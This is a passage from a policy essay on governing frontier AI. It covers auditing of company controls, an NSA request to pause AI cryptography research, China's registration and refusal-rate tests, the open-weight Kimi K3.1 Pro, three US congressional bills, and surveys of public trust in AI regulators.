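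Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors a month before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. An auditor whom a company chooses and pays may also hesitate to report problems. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but the law requires financial audits and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly.

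The next request concerned research rather than a finished model. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in the encryption that protects private data.

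On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in the statement.

The NSA has the expertise to judge these findings, but it also breaks other countries' codes and may want to keep a weakness secret longer than is good for everyone else. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. No public body outside the intelligence services had a formal part in the companies' decision.

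### How China controls its developers

China has regulated its AI companies through published rules since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. The chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not include content that might subvert state power.

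A technical standard from 2024 turns these principles into tests. A company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and people's rights. It also has to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. To prevent excessive caution, the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set of ordinary questions. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also tested companies' models themselves.

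Chinese developers can read these thresholds, while American companies outside the early access framework cannot read theirs. But China's tests are designed mainly to protect the Communist Party from criticism, so a chatbot that is good at hacking could still pass. A company that challenged the regulator in court would have little chance of winning, because the courts also answer to the Party.

The government also has informal ways to control developers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the government had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets.

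### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and do not mention publishing a model's weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model harder to misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous version scored 33 percent, so the precaution reduced the improvement by only about a sixth (9.5 ÷ 57.5).

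Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up performance that customers might have paid for. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model on the missing material, and Moonshot cannot withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow legal path to regulating these models domestically. The United States can therefore most easily restrict its own companies' closed models, which the companies can also withdraw themselves.

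### Three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress that would give the government clearer authority over powerful models. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who would decide |
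|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Companies, without binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The regulator, whose approval companies would need before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The regulator, with evaluators inside companies and power to limit how fast capabilities grow; courts could also hold developers liable for harm to others |

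The FRONTIER Act would leave companies the most freedom and depend on the government noticing a danger in time. The MONITOR Act would require a decision on every advanced model, so a regulator short of experts could delay safe models or approve models without proper checks. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could see problems during development while developers can still fix them fairly easily, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

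All three proposals would give the job to the Commerce Department, whose leaders face allegations of obstructing investigations into chip smuggling. Conner wants any power to restrict models to come with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such limits may matter as much as the choice between the proposals, because even a well-designed test offers little protection if a minister can ignore the result. None of the proposals is law, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

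### Whom people trust

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Across these countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country, but this ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece.

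The sample was large, with more than 28,000 adults outside the United States and a separate American survey. But nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which probably raised the EU's score, and Pew did not survey China. The word "effectively" could also refer to either capacity or trustworthiness. Someone who distrusts China may think it can't control its companies or that it controls them for the wrong purposes. The interviews took place before the American decisions of 2026, so they don't measure how those decisions affected trust.

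Americans are sceptical of both main candidates for controlling AI in their country, the government and the companies that develop it. In another Pew survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 62 percent of 5,410 adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Most of the 1,013 AI experts in the survey shared both doubts, although many of them worked for such companies.

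Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and about three-quarters favoured international laws on AI. The researchers did not ask them to choose between such laws and their own country's lead in AI, or whether they would let foreign inspectors into their country's data centres.
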